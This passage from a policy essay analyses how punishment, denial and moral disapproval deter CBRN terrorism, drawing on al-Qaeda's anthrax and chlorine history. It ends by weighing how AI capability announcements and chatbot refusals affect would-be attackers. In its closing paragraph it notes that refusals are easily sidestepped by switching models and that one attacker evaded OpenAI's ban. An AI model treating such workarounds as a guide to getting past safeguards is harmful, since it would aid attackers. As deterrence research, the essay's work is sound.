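It is very hard to show that denial has deterred anyone from using a CBRN weapon, because a person who decides not to try usually leaves no evidence. Harmouch's view that American intelligence agencies stopped al-Qaeda draws on Michael Morell, a former acting head of the CIA. Morell had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and he was describing attacks the agencies prevented rather than deterred. Repeated failures may also have discouraged al-Qaeda from trying again, but its leaders still call for such weapons in the texts Harmouch cites, which suggests that any discouragement was incomplete.

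A quiet period can also be misleading. Trager and Zagorcheva warn that a highly motivated group may hold back only to prepare a larger attack. This is especially hard to rule out for a biological weapon, which could take years of work with no visible violence.

### Suppliers and financiers

An attacker who doesn't fear punishment may depend on people who do. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that financiers are often less fanatical than the people who carry out attacks, and that investigators can sometimes find the financiers by concentrating on the largest attacks.

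Suppose a supplier would earn $100,000 from a sale but face a 10% chance of prison. The sale is worthwhile only if the supplier would go to prison for less than $1 million, and most people with a career and a family would not. Denial has much less effect on this decision, because the buyer pays whether or not the attack works. Threats of punishment are therefore a better way to deter suppliers, and denial is better against suicidal attackers. Lieber and Press argue that states that sponsor terrorists also have a great deal to lose.

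After al-Qaeda lost its Afghan anthrax laboratory in 2001, the biologist Yazid Sufaat tried to restart the work in Indonesia. He approached a man in the microbiology division of an institute there, who was related to the militant leader who had recommended Sufaat to al-Qaeda. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, the relative refused to help despite this family connection. He may have feared prison, objected morally or just not wanted to be involved.

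Deterring the people who help terrorists could become less effective if, as the European Leadership Network suggests, language models reduce terrorists' reliance on middlemen. Threats against people who provide money and materials would still be useful.

### Supporters and moral limits

Supporters can deter an organisation by threatening to withdraw their approval. In a May 2010 letter, bin Laden told his deputies to cancel attacks that might needlessly kill civilians in Muslim countries, and worried about losing Muslims' sympathy (NDTV). The Combating Terrorism Center describes the letter as part of a plan to regain Muslims' trust after regional groups had killed thousands of Muslim civilians.

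This concern seems to have extended to chemical weapons. *Al Qaeda Worried Collateral Damage From Chemical Attacks Would Hurt Its Image* (Purvis, 2012) reports that captured documents indicate al-Qaeda suspended its use of chlorine in 2007 while it waited for guidance. This is the most direct evidence that a group held back from using a CBRN weapon because of what people would think. But it was only a pause, and chlorine's poor results gave the group another reason to pause. The Islamic State later used chlorine.

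Concern for Muslim lives did not extend to Americans. The Intercept (2015) reports that bin Laden thought the deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan were too few to change American policy, and wanted large attacks on the United States. Nasir bin Hamd al-Fahd's religious ruling presented the use of weapons of mass destruction as retaliation in kind. According to Stenersen, he cited a claim that American weapons had killed nearly ten million Muslims.

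A foreign government is poorly placed to dispute al-Qaeda's religious reasoning with the group's supporters. Muslim scholars might do better, because they can challenge it on religious grounds. *Al Qaeda's Religious Justification of Nuclear Terrorism* (Mowatt-Larssen, 2010) examines the debate about these weapons within Muslim societies.

Moral appeals have to come from someone whose opinion the attacker values. A cult member may care only about the leader's opinion, and a would-be school shooter may care most about online admirers who want more deaths. The table gives rough judgements for each kind of actor, based on the inequality and the cases above.

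| Actor | Punishment | Denial | Disapproval from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist organisation | Can work if it threatens the group's cause | Can work, but may shift the attack elsewhere | Strong where supporters might be harmed |
| Apocalyptic cult | Weak | Weak unless success looks almost impossible | Weak, though some members may defect |
| Suicidal lone actor | Almost none | Promising, because few people persist for long | Weak, unless it comes from someone close |
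| Insider | Strong if the person expects to be identified | Limited by existing skill and access | Uncertain |
| Criminal | Strong | Strong against poisoning, weak against hoaxes | Uncertain |
| Supplier or financier | Strong if they suspect the plan | Weak, because they are paid anyway | Possibly strong |

### Did public warnings give al-Qaeda the idea?

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who became bin Laden's deputy, wrote to al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif, about a book on biological weapons. The journalist Alan Cullison later found the message on a computer he had bought in Kabul. Al-Zawahiri wrote that despite the weapons' extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easy they were to produce.

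René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in their article for the Combating Terrorism Center and suggest that he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

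The message is strong evidence that Western alarm influenced al-Zawahiri's interest in biological weapons, because he was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent it. It is weaker evidence that the alarm caused al-Qaeda's wider interest in weapons of mass destruction. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced that interest to Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack in Tokyo. According to Harmouch, al-Qaeda also paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan during the 1990s. The warnings may have directed an existing ambition towards biological weapons. The chemical and biological programme that al-Zawahiri and Atif began in May 1999 started with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000.

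Saying nothing could also do harm. Voters are unlikely to pay for vaccines or laboratory security against a danger nobody has described, and a relative who finds something strange may not know to report it. A warning can make attackers more confident of success even as the defences it helps fund reduce their actual chances. Because al-Zawahiri mentioned claims that such weapons were easy to make, officials could reduce the harm from warnings by explaining the danger and the defences without suggesting that anyone could carry out an attack. They could also publicise how often such plots have failed.

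AI companies have a harder time convincing would-be attackers that they would fail. When a company says its model may soon help novices cause severe biological harm, the public needs that information to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, but the same announcement could encourage an attacker. Companies can withhold technical details, but they can't reassure people that novices will fail if their own tests no longer support that claim. Nobody has measured whether such announcements affect would-be attackers.

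### Discouraged or redirected?

People who give up on one weapon may use another, as some of the plotters on Binder's list did. In a letter described by The Intercept, al-Qaeda's chief of external operations complained that his men lacked materials and weapons, and suggested simpler means such as household knives, fuel and vehicles.

A defence can still be useful if it redirects attackers to other targets. In 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, partly because they were easier targets than better-protected American sites. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that this doesn't prove defences are futile, because terrorists would have more reason to attack if they could easily hit the targets they value most.

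Whether redirecting attackers saves lives depends on the kind of plot they give up. Suppose safeguards persuade 20 people to abandon poison plots that would have killed one person each on average, and half of them instead carry out shootings that kill four people each. Deaths rise from 20 to 40. But if the plots involve a contagious agent, and one in 1,000 would have caused an epidemic with 2.5 million deaths (Righetti's central estimate), each abandoned plot prevents 2,500 deaths on average, far more than almost any shooting causes. Safeguards against contagious agents are therefore worth having even if everyone they discourage carries out a shooting instead, while the case for safeguards against crude poisons depends more on what people do next.

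There is no good evidence yet on how visible AI safeguards affect whether attackers pursue CBRN weapons. A refusal is a small obstacle, because asking another chatbot takes a minute. The possibility of a report to the police may be a stronger deterrent, but it could also push people towards open-weight models. The Tumbler Ridge attacker got round OpenAI's ban, but she used guns, so her case is weak evidence about whether safeguards discourage CBRN attacks. Researchers could learn more by studying whether people drop the subject after a refusal, try another model or start asking about guns and bombs. Companies can see some of this on their own services, but not what a user asks a rival's chatbot or does offline.
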